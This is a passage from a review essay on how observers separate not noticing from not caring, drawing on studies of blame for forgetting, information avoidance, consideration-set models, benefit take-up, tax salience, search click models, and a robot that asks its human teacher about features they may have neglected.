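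Murray and colleagues tested whether people blame a forgetful person less if he cared about the task. In their first two experiments, a man named Randy promises his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. He then gets a phone call and drives past the shop while thinking about the call. In the third, he forgets to submit a travel form for a conference. The stories varied how much Randy cared and how stressful the call was. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in blame each factor explained after the researchers controlled for the other.

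| Experiment | Participants | How much Randy cared | How stressful the call was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cake) | 281 | 3% | 5% |
| 2 (cake) | 399 | 3% | 15% |
| 3 (travel form) | 387 | 0.3% | 36% |

Participants blamed Randy less for forgetting when he was under more stress. They also blamed him less when he cared more, but this effect was small in the first two experiments and too small to detect in the third. Because stress makes it harder to remember, Murray and colleagues conclude that people judge responsibility for forgetting mainly by what the person was capable of.

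Murray and colleagues consider the objection that stress is itself a clue to values. In the third experiment, the stressful call is about Randy's father, who is in hospital with chest pain, and the other is about a spare football ticket. Someone who loses track of a form because of a football ticket may not think the form is very important. They answer that if people were using stress in this way, the direct statements about how much Randy cared should have made more difference. This answer isn't decisive, because participants also learn from the calls, but not from the statements, what the form was competing with.

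In the second experiment, some participants read that Randy didn't really care about the ingredients. They rated his concern at 2.3 out of 7 when he forgot under high stress and 1.7 when he forgot under low stress, so they may have treated the less excusable lapse as further evidence of low concern. But the evidence for this is weak, because the ratings hardly differed in the third experiment (3.1 and 3.0).

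*Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants, who ordinarily blamed a person more for a failure if the person gave forgetting as an excuse. Participants tended to think that the person could and should have prevented the lapse. They were more lenient when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

A reputation for forgetfulness doesn't clearly change how much people blame someone for a lapse. In two experiments reported in *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, by Irving, Murray and colleagues, 495 people read about a man who burns a friend's birthday cake or misses his bus stop because he is thinking about something else. They blamed him about equally whether he was normally forgetful or conscientious. Further experiments suggested that participants blamed a forgetful man more because they saw forgetfulness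 as a flaw, but less because they assumed he had less control over his thoughts, and that these two effects cancelled out. The evidence for the separate effects is weaker than the evidence that the overall difference is small, because it depends on a statistical analysis of how participants' ratings varied together.

### Why people punish a failure to think

These experiments suggest that people blame forgetful agents even when they know the agents cared. In *One thought too few*, Sarin and Cushman (2024) consider several explanations of why people punish negligence. People may be reacting to the harm, inferring that the negligent person has a bad character, or punishing an earlier deliberate choice, such as staying up all night before a long drive. Sarin and Cushman accept that these explanations cover many important cases, but argue that people also punish someone merely for failing to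 think of information that would have helped avoid a serious risk. In their view, punishing such a failure makes it less likely to happen again, even if the person had no deliberate control over it.

Sarin and Cushman (2017), in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, reported three studies that bear on this proposal. In the first, participants assigned punishment to negligent people whether or not harm occurred. In the second, they assigned more punishment to people who were negligent but caused no harm than to people who caused harm without negligence. In the third, they considered punishment successful only if the person stopped being negligent, not if only the harm stopped.

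The first two results are strong evidence against the idea that people punish negligence only because of its outcome. People may still be inferring something about character, since a negligent person may seem careless even when nothing goes wrong. The third result doesn't rule this out either, because somebody who stops being negligent may also have become a more careful person. That result shows what people think punishment is for, but not whether punishment improves anybody's thinking.

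If Sarin and Cushman are right, observers can punish a person severely without thinking that the person didn't care. A piano teacher might scold a pupil for forgetting to count, so that the pupil remembers next time, without thinking that the pupil dislikes music.

In experiments described in *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), people still blamed identical reckless acts more harshly when the harm was severe than when it was minor. One reason is that observers infer more carelessness from severe harm, which can mislead them about a person's values. Alessandra, for example, forgot her dog just as completely whether the dog died or a passer-by broke the window in time to save it.

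*Varieties of Negligence* (2026) proposes that people judge a failure of thought by how it came about, and describes three dimensions along which such failures vary. One is whether the person lacked diligence. Diligence may indicate how much a person cares about something, because they can decide to write a note or set an alarm while they still have it in mind.

### Choosing not to know

Choosing not to find something out can reveal more about values than forgetting, because the person has had a chance to weigh the effort of looking against what they might learn. Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024), in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, give the example of Rose, who is on her way to the dentist. She parks in a spot with a sign saying whether and when it is reserved, but she doesn't stop to read it. The spot turns out to be reserved for people with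 disabilities, and a man who can't park there misses his therapy session. If Rose considers the matter sensibly, she reads the sign when

$$p \times w \times \text{harm} > \text{cost of checking}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the spot is reserved and $w$ is how much she counts another person's loss compared with her own. Suppose the chance is 30% and the man's loss is 100. If reading the sign costs 1, she should read it unless $w$ is below one thirtieth, so by driving past she suggests that she hardly counts his loss at all. If she could find out only by waiting a long time for an attendant, at a cost of 30, she would skip the check at any $w$ below 1. That would be true of almost anybody, so skipping it says little about her.

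Kovacevic and colleagues found that people's judgments of responsibility partly follow this reasoning. Participants held characters like Rose more responsible when they had skipped an easy check than when they had no way of knowing, and less responsible when the check took more effort. Across one set of stories, the more a character seemed to have cared about finding out, the less responsible participants held them (correlation of −0.68).

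The chance of harm should matter as much as the effort of checking under the formula, but changing the chance of harm had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the supposedly improbable harms were fairly likely. Participants' judgments also did not clearly differ between characters who skipped an easy check and those who knew about the harm. This doesn't establish that people see the two as equally bad, and an earlier study of culpability found that people judged the knowing characters more harshly.

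Whether people look at information should give the clearest evidence about their values when the information is free. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had people choose between taking \$6 while a stranger got \$1, and an equal split of \$5 each. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose the equal split. A second group could see only their own payments, and there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that the \$6 option was better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but only 56% did. When taking \$6 did leave the stranger with \$1, only 38% of this group chose the equal split.

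By choosing the equal split, a participant gives up \$1 so that the stranger gets \$4 more. Anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than a quarter of their own will choose it. Such a person has good reason to click, because the information might change their choice. If 74% of people are like this, at least 74% should have clicked. The shortfall of 18 percentage points suggests that some people refused information that would have led them to be generous. The groups were small, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but Vu and colleagues combined experiments with 6,531 participants in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) and found that 40% avoided such information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everybody received it.

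Refusing free information therefore doesn't show that a person doesn't care about others at all. Someone who didn't care what the stranger got would have no reason to avoid finding out. Some people who refuse may expect that knowing would make them feel obliged to be generous, and would rather not face the choice. They value being fair, or at least seeing themselves as fair, but they don't go out of their way to help the stranger. Others may click through the screens without thinking about the button, in which case the explanation is inattention.

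### When an oversight is good evidence

An example with invented numbers shows which further facts help an observer most. Suppose 80% of a woman's friends care about her birthday, and 30% of her friends have a poor memory, whether or not they care. Friends who care forget it 5% of the time if they have a good memory and 50% if they have a poor one. Friends who don't care forget it 50% and 80% of the time. If she tells them that their forgetting hurt her, those who care take more trouble and their rates fall to 1% and 10%, while the rates for those who don't care fall only to 40% and 70%.

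| What she knows about a friend | Probability that the friend cares |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | 80% |
| forgot once | 56% |
| forgot two years running, and she said nothing | 46% |
| forgot once, heard that it hurt her, and forgot again | 17% |
| forgot hers but remembered those of three people the friend cares about | 37% |
| forgot hers and those of three people the friend cares about | 71% |

If a friend forgets someone's birthday twice, the second time adds little evidence that the friend doesn't care, because a poor memory would explain both. It is much stronger evidence if the person had already spoken to the friend about the first time, since even a forgetful friend can write down a date. Whether the friend remembers other people's birthdays also helps show if memory is to blame. If the friend forgets everyone's, the person has little reason to take it personally.

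People may make too little use of such comparisons. In the research on being forgotten, participants made excuses for a forgetter in a story even when told that this person had paid attention to others but not to the person they forgot.

High stakes make an oversight better evidence of low concern when the person has had time to act on them. The father in Texas had as much at stake as anyone could, but a momentary lapse doesn't depend on the stakes. Over several weeks, the stakes can affect whether a parent asks the daycare centre to call if the child doesn't arrive, or starts leaving a bag on the back seat as a reminder. An observer should consider the danger the parent could foresee rather than how badly things turned out. Even a parent who takes no precautions may love the child and be certain of never forgetting her. Levin and colleagues' students were similarly confident they would notice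 changes that hardly anyone sees.

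## How have economists and search engines separated not noticing from not wanting?

Someone who forgets a birthday usually leaves other clues to how much they care, but a shop whose muesli doesn't sell may have only its sales records. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive. The shop needs to know whether shoppers dislike the muesli or haven't noticed it, so that it can decide whether to improve the recipe or move the muesli to a better place on the shelf. To investigate, it can change what is on sale and watch what people buy instead.

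### Taking an option away

Economists call the options that a person actually considers the *consideration set*. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that people choose what they like best from this set, and work out what an observer can infer from the choices alone. If somebody chooses A while B is available but chooses something else once B is removed, the observer can infer that the person had noticed B and prefers A to it.

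This rests on an assumption about attention. If a person hasn't noticed an option, removing it must not change which other options they notice. Write $\Gamma(S)$ for what the person notices among the available options $S$. Then

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus B) \quad \text{whenever } B \notin \Gamma(S)$$

Suppose a person picks A when B is available, but picks something else once B is removed. If they hadn't noticed B, removing it wouldn't have changed the options they were considering, and they would have picked A again. So they must have noticed B, and since they chose A over it, they prefer A to B.

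Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The four products, here called granola, muesli, oats and cornflakes, are listed from most to least liked. The first aisle holds two products. Oats and cornflakes go there whenever they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and granola fills any space left over.

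| In stock | First aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| all four | oats, cornflakes | oats |
| all but cornflakes | oats, muesli | muesli |
| muesli and granola | muesli, granola | granola |

When the cornflakes run out, she switches from oats to muesli, so she prefers oats to cornflakes. When the oats run out too, she switches from muesli to granola, so she prefers muesli to oats, and therefore to cornflakes. Yet she never buys muesli while cornflakes are in stock, and she would buy the cornflakes if the shop had only those two. An observer who went by her direct choices would wrongly conclude that she prefers cornflakes. Once the observer knows that she prefers muesli, they can infer that she hadn't noticed it whenever she buys cornflakes with muesli in stock.

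The assumption is plausible both for people who are unaware of some options and for people who know all the options and decide which are worth considering. The test therefore works for both ignorance and inattention, but it can't show which one led someone to ignore an option.

The test can go wrong on a crowded shelf. Suppose a shopper buys A and overlooks both B and C. The shop removes B, and with the shelf less crowded, the shopper notices C, likes it better than A and buys it instead. An observer using the test would wrongly conclude that the shopper had noticed B and rejected it.

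The test also works only if the person's choice changes when other options are removed. If a canteen worker buys a sandwich whatever else is on the counter, the worker may like sandwiches best or may not notice anything else, and removing other dishes won't show which.

### When people notice an option only some of the time

Real shoppers vary in what they buy, even from the same shelf. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, explain this by giving each option $a$ a fixed probability $\gamma(a)$ that the person notices it. The person then takes the best of whatever they have noticed, or nothing if they have noticed nothing:

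$$P(a) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \text{ better than } a} \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)$$

Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but people notice A only 30% of the time and B 60% of the time. They buy A whenever they notice it, and they buy B if they notice B and miss A, which happens 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. B outsells A, so an observer who counted purchases would conclude that people prefer B.

| On sale | Buy A | Buy B | Buy nothing |
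|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| only B | – | 60% | 40% |
| only A | 30% | – | 70% |

Removing A raises B's share to 60%, because people who notice both products now buy B. Removing B leaves A at 30%, because everyone who noticed A was already buying it. Only A takes customers from the other product, so people prefer A. The last two rows also show how often people notice each product, since everyone who notices a product buys it when it is the only one available.

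A shop that never sells one product alone can use the customers who leave empty-handed. Add a product C that people notice half the time. They then buy nothing 28% of the time from A and B, 35% from A and C, and 20% from B and C. Manzini and Mariotti show that

$$\gamma(A) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.35}{0.20}} = 0.30$$

The chance of missing A appears twice above the line, and the chances of missing B and C cancel out.

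The noisy choice rule gives a different prediction only when B is removed. It assumes that the remaining options keep their proportions when one disappears. Starting from the same 30%, 42% and 28%, it also predicts that B rises to 60% when A is removed, but it predicts that A rises to 52% when B is removed. The shop therefore has to remove B, its bestseller, to find out whether customers overlook A or just choose noisily.

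Inferring this much from sales figures requires strong assumptions. One is that how often people notice an option doesn't depend on what else is on sale. Manzini and Mariotti show that if it could depend on this in any way at all, the model could explain every pattern of choices. Another is that all the choices follow one ranking. If half the customers preferred B, removing either product would raise sales of the other.

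The model is also less useful for options that people reject outright, because anyone who buys nothing is counted as having noticed nothing. A worker who sees that only curry is left, dislikes it and goes without lunch is counted as not having noticed the curry. The model can show which of two acceptable products people prefer, but it treats a product that nobody wants as unnoticed.

### Farmers who overlooked their own data

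Field researchers can rarely take options away, so they usually change what people know or notice. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) surveyed 489 seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water to grow. The farmers had 18 years of experience on average, but 86% couldn't say how big their pods were. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines.

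The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 farmers, the researchers sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size separately. For the other 52, they tried a range of set weights. The median farmer in the first group could have earned an estimated 7% more by using the best of their own sizes throughout. In the second group, the estimated gain from moving to the best size was 38%. The farmers did much better on the spacing between pods, which they kept track of. For 80% of those tested, the best distance was 15 centimetres, which most of them already used.

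The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, but did not measurably change their pod size in the next growing cycle. The researchers then gave each farmer a table summarising the results from their own plot. About two months later, pods were about 7 grams heavier than expected from the control group's results. Pods had averaged 106 grams at the start of the study.

Indifference doesn't explain this well, because the farmers stood to earn more and apparently responded once they saw how. But the 7-gram effect is significant only at the 10% level, and it loses even that significance when the researchers allow for fixed differences between farmers. The contrast between the two follow-ups is better supported. Besides drawing attention to pod size, the table told the farmers which size had done best, which they could otherwise have learned only by tracking hundreds of pods.

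Hanna and colleagues trace the oversight to what the farmers believed beforehand. A farmer who thinks that pod size probably doesn't matter won't make the effort to track it, and so never sees the evidence that it does. Suppose tracking takes effort worth 1 and would bring in 38 if pod size matters. A farmer who thinks there is a 1% chance that it matters expects to gain only 0.38, and doesn't bother. In value-guided construal, people weigh the effort against how useful the thing really is, so they can't lose much by leaving it out. In Hanna and colleagues' model, there is no limit to how much the farmer can lose, because the false belief causes the inattention, which keeps the belief from being corrected.

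### Information or help with claiming food benefits

People who don't claim a benefit may not know that they qualify, or may know but find the paperwork too much trouble. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, compared remedies for these problems among about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 and over. All of them probably qualified for SNAP, the US food stamp programme, but weren't enrolled. For older people who qualify, the benefits average about $1,500 a year, or about 15% of household income.

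The researchers sent nothing to a third of these people. Another third got a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a telephone number for applying, and later a reminder postcard. The rest got nearly the same letter and postcard, but with the number of a non-profit organisation whose staff filled in the application and helped collect the documents. Nine months later, 6% of the first group had enrolled, 11% of the second and 18% of the third.

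The letter therefore added 5 percentage points and the help another 7. About 30% of people telephoned in both groups, so the help probably had its effect during and after the call.

Ignorance may explain some of the 7 points as well as the 5, because the staff who helped with paperwork also told callers roughly how much they would get. Someone who expects $300 a year instead of the true $1,500 won't apply if applying takes effort worth $400, but might if they heard the right amount or if help reduced the effort to $200. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model allows for such misjudgments, so a response to help doesn't show that the person had the facts right.

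Leaving out the postcard reduced the letter's effect by about 20%, or one percentage point. The postcard was a reminder, so the researchers see a role for inattention. But some people may have missed the letter altogether, and the postcard would have given them new information.

Even in the third group, 82% hadn't enrolled, but an observer couldn't infer from this alone that they didn't want the money. About 70% never telephoned, and these people looked needier on average than those who did. Some may not have opened the envelope. Others applied unsuccessfully, since about a quarter of applications failed.

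### Why people keep an expensive drug plan

Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, can choose each year among about 50 private prescription drug plans. If they do nothing, their old plan normally continues. Only about 10% switch in a given year, although many would save money by switching.

Every Part D plan must send its members a notice of next year's changes, and a free website compares costs, so lack of information isn't an obvious explanation for why few members switch. Members also seem to care about money. A December 2025 review, *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?*, reports that when people reached a gap in their coverage and had to pay more for their medicines, adherence to prescriptions fell by 14% among those with no extra insurance for the gap and by 3% among those who had it.

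In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) ask whether people stay in their plan because they never look at others or because they look and find switching too much trouble. In their model, events such as a price rise may prompt a person to look, and only those who look compare the plans and choose one.

The researchers separate these stages by using the different information that matters at each. Members learn from the notice that their own premium is going up, which may prompt them to look. Only after they start looking do they learn how the new premium compares with those of other plans. A few people, nearly all of them new members, have no old plan to keep and have to choose one, so their choices show what people want from a plan when inattention isn't possible.

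In the 2019 version of the paper, which uses records of 100,000 people, Heiss and colleagues estimate that only 32% of members who could keep their old plan look at the alternatives in a given year. A $100 rise in the annual premium increases that share by about 10 percentage points. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the people who keep their plan haven't compared it with any other, so staying is weak evidence of whether they like it.

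A model without the attention stage has to attribute all of this to the trouble of switching. It estimates that trouble at over $1,000 on average, which is hard to believe when the average premium is about $550 a year. Adding a simple attention stage lowers the estimate to about $660. In the full model, switching is almost no trouble for the most careful choosers and a great deal of trouble for the least careful. If it were no trouble for anybody, the model predicts that about 29% would switch, and no more than 32% could, because the rest aren't looking.

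These estimates depend on the assumption that new and existing members want much the same from a plan. The two groups choose from similar plans and live in similar areas, but the new members are younger. A price rise might also annoy people into leaving, which the model would count as attention.

### Results that nobody clicked

Search engines have a similar problem with the results that people don't click. A person may have read a result and found it useless, or may never have looked that far down the page. *Linear-PAL* (2026) uses the standard *position-based model*, in which a click requires the person both to examine the result and to find it relevant:

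$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examines position } k) \times P(\text{finds the item relevant})$$

A click rate alone can't separate attention from value, because it is the product of the two, as in the model of the robot's teacher. Suppose 36% of people click result X at the top of the page and 18% click result Y in fourth place. The table gives two explanations for the difference and what each predicts if X and Y swap places.

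| | People rarely look at fourth place | People look at both places equally |
|---|---|---|
| Examine first place | 90% | 90% |
| Examine fourth place | 30% | 90% |
| Find X relevant | 40% | 40% |
| Find Y relevant | 60% | 20% |
| Click X in fourth place | 12% | 36% |
| Click Y in first place | 54% | 18% |

The swap shows which explanation is right, and therefore whether Y is better than X, but not how many people look at each position. If 36% of people click X at the top and 12% click it in fourth place, they look at the top position three times as often as the fourth. But 90% might look at the top and 40% of them find X relevant, or 60% might look and 60% of them find it relevant. Researchers usually settle this by assumption, for example that everybody looks at the top result. That is harmless for ranking results, but it means that clicks can't show how many people have no use for X.

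Position can affect people's choices even when they notice a result. People may trust the engine to put the best results first, so a person can look at the fourth result and pass it over because of its rank. The position-based model counts this person as not having looked.

### How much a search engine has to move things

A few swaps may not be enough. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example with four items in two different orders.

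| Position | First order | Clicks | Second order | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

If everybody examines the top position, A has a relevance of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and 80% of people examine the second position. C gets twice as many clicks as D in the same position, so it must be twice as relevant. But C's relevance could be anything from 0.4, if everybody examines the third position, to 1, if only 40% do. C could therefore be the most relevant of the four items or less than half as relevant as A.

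The difficulty arises because no item has appeared in both the top half and the bottom half. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) gives a general condition. In a graph with a dot for each position, a line joins two dots if the same item has appeared in both positions. An observer can recover the items' relevance if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots. If the engine also showed A in third place and 45% of people clicked it, the observer could infer that half of people examine that position and that C's relevance is 0.8.

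A good search engine makes few such swaps, because it is designed to put the best results on top every time. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, investigate reports that ranking models learn less from clicks collected by better search engines. They study *two-tower models*, in which one neural network estimates an item's relevance and another estimates the effect of its position. The model adds the two estimates and converts the sum into the probability of a click.

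Hager and colleagues prove that researchers can separate the effect of position from that of relevance without moving the same item, as long as similar items appear in different positions. If two almost identical hotels appear first and fifth, and relevance changes smoothly with the features in the data, the difference in their clicks must come mostly from position.

They also find that the engine's earlier rankings introduce no bias if the model describes users perfectly. But if the model makes errors that depend on where items tend to appear, those rankings can amplify the errors. Suppose an engine ranks hotels partly by their photographs, but a model trained on its clicks uses only prices and locations. Hotels with attractive photographs sit near the top and get more clicks, and the model attributes the extra clicks to position. It then overestimates how often people overlooked the lower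 hotels rather than seeing and rejecting them. Hager and colleagues propose a way of reweighting the data that reduces this kind of error.

A more common correction gives more weight to clicks in positions where people seldom look. If people look at a position 10% of the time, one click there counts as ten. *Linear-PAL* notes that the resulting estimates become erratic when people are unlikely to look at a position. At 1%, a single accidental click would count as a hundred.

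### Items that never reached the screen

Recommender systems, which pick the videos, articles or products that a person sees, have the added problem that most items never appear. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) makes this point about academic libraries, where an ebook may go unopened because nobody has come across it. A system that recommends only what people clicked before collects no evidence about whether they would want anything else.

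Researchers also differ in how they interpret items that were shown but not clicked. *Generative Long-term User Interest Modeling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) treats them as less interesting than the items the person clicked, but not as uninteresting. This avoids inferring dislike, but still assumes that the person considered them. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) describes a method for finding products to use as negative examples in training, and warns against interpreting the results as a customer's hidden dislikes. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news, acknowledges that its records of what people were shown are incomplete and that clicks are an imperfect measure of attention.

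*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes earlier work on items that do badly because the system tends to show them beside popular ones. Models that treat each click as a choice among the items on display can reduce this bias, much as economists compare a choice with the options available.

Showing items at random removes the influence of a recommendation system's earlier guesses. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses tests by the website Upworthy, which showed the same article and picture under randomly assigned headlines, so a difference in clicks reflects the wording alone. The study contrasts this with ordinary recommendation records, in which a click rate mixes an item's appeal with how often, where and to whom the system showed it. But even a random test can't separate noticing from wanting,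 because a headline may win by getting noticed or because more people want to read the story it promises.

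## What can an observer do to find out which it was?

Shops can rearrange their shelves and search engines can swap their results, but the people running them still have to infer what customers or users noticed from what they chose. An observer who can talk to the agent or change the agent's situation can do better. In the canteen, a colleague might mention the curry, give a vaguer hint, wait for a quieter day or ask the worker what the canteen sells.

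The table shows the chance that each of the three workers buys curry at the next lunch, assuming that a vague hint reminds anyone who knows about the counter, that a quiet lunch raises the inattentive worker's chance of thinking of it from one in five to two in five, and that a discount makes the curry worth 2 more to everyone.

| What the colleague or the canteen does | Ignorant | Inattentive | Indifferent |
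|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 18% | 12% |
| informs: "There's a curry counter round the corner" | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| points out that something is missing: "Have you thought of everything they sell?" | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| raises the stakes: a discount on curry | 0% | 20% to 39% | 50% |
| lowers the cost of thinking: a quiet lunch with no phone calls | 0% | 35% | 12% |
| asks: "What does the canteen sell?" | leaves out the curry | names it | names it |

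Telling a worker about the curry counter shows whether they are indifferent to it, because only a worker who has no use for curry carries on as before. It doesn't separate ignorance from inattention, because the ignorant worker learns about the counter, the inattentive one is reminded of it, and both then take the curry into account. It also spoils any later test, since a worker who has been told about the counter is no longer ignorant of it. The colleague should therefore try the question or the vague hint first, and name the curry only afterwards.

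The vague hint separates ignorance from inattention because it helps only somebody who already has the information. However, an ignorant worker might respond to it by looking round the corner, so the 0% is a slight simplification. A quiet lunch wouldn't prompt the worker to look, but it produces a smaller difference, so the colleague would need to watch many lunches to see it.

Raising the stakes with a discount is harder to interpret. The discount shifts half of the indifferent workers' purchases to curry, because at the new price they like it as much as a sandwich. The inattentive worker also buys more curry, by an amount that depends on whether the discount makes the worker think of curry more often (39%) or not (20%). If the canteen advertises the discount, it also tells everybody about the curry.

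### Checking what people know

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) combined a reminder with a test of knowledge. At a supermarket in northern California, price tags left out the 7.375% sales tax, which was added at the till. For three weeks, the researchers gave about 750 products, including cosmetics and deodorants, a second tag showing the price with tax. Sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with other products in the same aisle and with two other shops.

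The shoppers did care about money. Judging by how they normally responded to prices, a real price rise of the same size would have cut sales by roughly 7% to 11%. The new tags had nearly the same effect, so most shoppers had apparently been leaving the tax out.

The tags alone can't show whether shoppers didn't know about the tax or didn't think of it, so Chetty and colleagues asked grocery shoppers which products were taxed. The median shopper got seven out of eight right, which makes inattention the better explanation. They acknowledge that the 750 new tags may have put people off, so they also looked at beer. American states levy one tax on beer that is included in the displayed price and another that is added at the till. Increases in the displayed tax reduced beer drinking about ten times as much as similar increases in the tax added at the till.

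A quiz like this can separate ignorance from inattention because it tests what people know when they aren't making the decision. Shoppers who, when asked, can say that deodorant is taxed may still not think of the tax at the shelf. But a quiz can overstate what people knew if the question prompts them to work out an answer they had never considered.

An observer can distinguish inattention from indifference by measuring how much the response grows when the stakes rise. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2016), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, found that tripling sales taxes nearly doubled shoppers' attention to them. Suppose the response to a tax is attention times sensitivity to price times the size of the tax. Shoppers who always think of the tax but care little about money will respond three times as strongly when it triples. Shoppers whose attention also doubles will respond six times as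 strongly. A response that grows faster than the tax therefore suggests inattention, although shoppers who knowingly disregard any amount below a dollar could produce the same pattern.

Morrison and Taubinsky (2023), in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, report a result that is harder to attribute to indifference. In their online shop, some people reacted too little to the tax and others too much, and higher stakes reduced both errors. Someone who didn't care about the tax would have no reason to overreact to it. People seem to guess the tax when little is at stake and calculate it when the stakes are higher.

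### A robot that asks about the laptop

In Merker and colleagues' paper, a robot watches a person carry a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances. It has to find out whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup level.

Most models of a human teacher use a single $\beta$ for the whole task, which treats a teacher who is careful about the cup as equally careful about everything else. Merker and colleagues' model allows attention to differ between features but, as described earlier, more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish a feature the teacher didn't attend to from one the teacher didn't value.

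The robot can, however, work out which features to ask about. A feature the teacher is controlling should vary little between demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at distances of 12, 45, 28, 60 and 20 centimetres, the variance is 377, compared with 0.5 for distances of 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30. To judge whether 377 is high, the robot needs data on how much this distance varies when people control it and when they don't. Merker and colleagues simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features and recorded the variances.

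The robot then compares hypotheses about which features the teacher neglected. For a hypothesis $H$,

$$P(H \mid \text{variances}) \propto P(H) \times \prod_i P(\text{variance}_i \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is controlled or neglected, as } H \text{ has it})$$

Suppose a spread this wide occurs in 40% of the simulations where the teacher neglects the laptop and 2% of those where the teacher controls the distance. If the robot initially thought the chance of neglect was 25%, it now thinks it is 87%. "Neglect" here covers both inattention and indifference, so the robot still has to ask which it was.

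The robot tells the teacher that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns from these, it assumes that the teacher was paying attention to the laptop. If the teacher now keeps a steady distance, the robot infers that the laptop matters. If the distance still varies as much as before, the robot infers a value close to zero, which means the teacher is indifferent.

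Before looking at any variances, the robot uses the language model GPT-5.2 to narrow down the features it might ask about. The robot gives the model a description of the task and a list of features, and the model classifies each feature by whether a typical person would expect trouble if the robot ignored it. In the simulations, this filter kept the laptop, the table, the bystander and the tilt of the cup, and removed an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

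### How well the questions worked

In the simulations, an artificial teacher gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the robot learned better rewards than robots that asked about random features, and did almost as well as one that had been told what the teacher had neglected. With two neglected features, it still had an advantage, though of varying size. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm because movements that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

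These teachers behaved exactly as the robot's model assumes, so Merker and colleagues also tested 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about, which was the distance to a person in one task and to a laptop in the other.

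| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward | With every demonstration weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| showed its own attempt | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| named the feature | +0.021 | −0.017 |

The scale runs from the lowest reward among the test movements to the highest. The gain is about 2% of that range, which is small but statistically clear.

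As the last column shows, naming the feature helped only when the robot assumed that people had concentrated on it, and so gave the new demonstrations less influence over the other features. When the researchers applied that assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So there is little evidence that people gave better demonstrations after hearing the explanation. The robot mostly gained from knowing how to interpret them. This is still an advantage of naming the feature, because a robot that hasn't named one has no good reason to assume that people were concentrating on it.

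People did change what they were doing, and most reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the named feature also varied more from person to person. For the distance to the bystander, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it. Merker and colleagues explain that the request had two natural readings, so some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the cup as far away as they could. A robot that combined their demonstrations might mistake this disagreement for neglect of the distance, although everyone was doing as it asked.

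The study didn't test whether the robot can recognise indifference. The researchers told participants at the start that all four goals mattered, and reminded them before each condition. They did this to measure the effect of directing attention, but it meant that no participant could truthfully reply that the laptop didn't matter. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test its diagnosis either. In the simulations, the teacher was indifferent only to the apple and the other distractors, which the language model had removed before the robot asked anything.

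The robot therefore identifies indifference largely through the filter, which relies on what people typically want. The filter is less helpful for people with unusual values. For example, a teacher whose laptop is broken and ready for the bin has to answer a needless question, and one who wants the cup kept away from the apple never gets the chance to explain. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could name the uncertain features and ask whether they matter before requesting demonstrations. That would be a better test of indifference, if people's answers are reliable.

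### Does asking change the answer?

Naming a feature may suggest that it ought to matter. A teacher who had never cared about the laptop might think the robot must have a reason for asking, and start steering around it. The robot would then conclude that the teacher had been inattentive, when its own question had created the preference or the teacher was just being polite.

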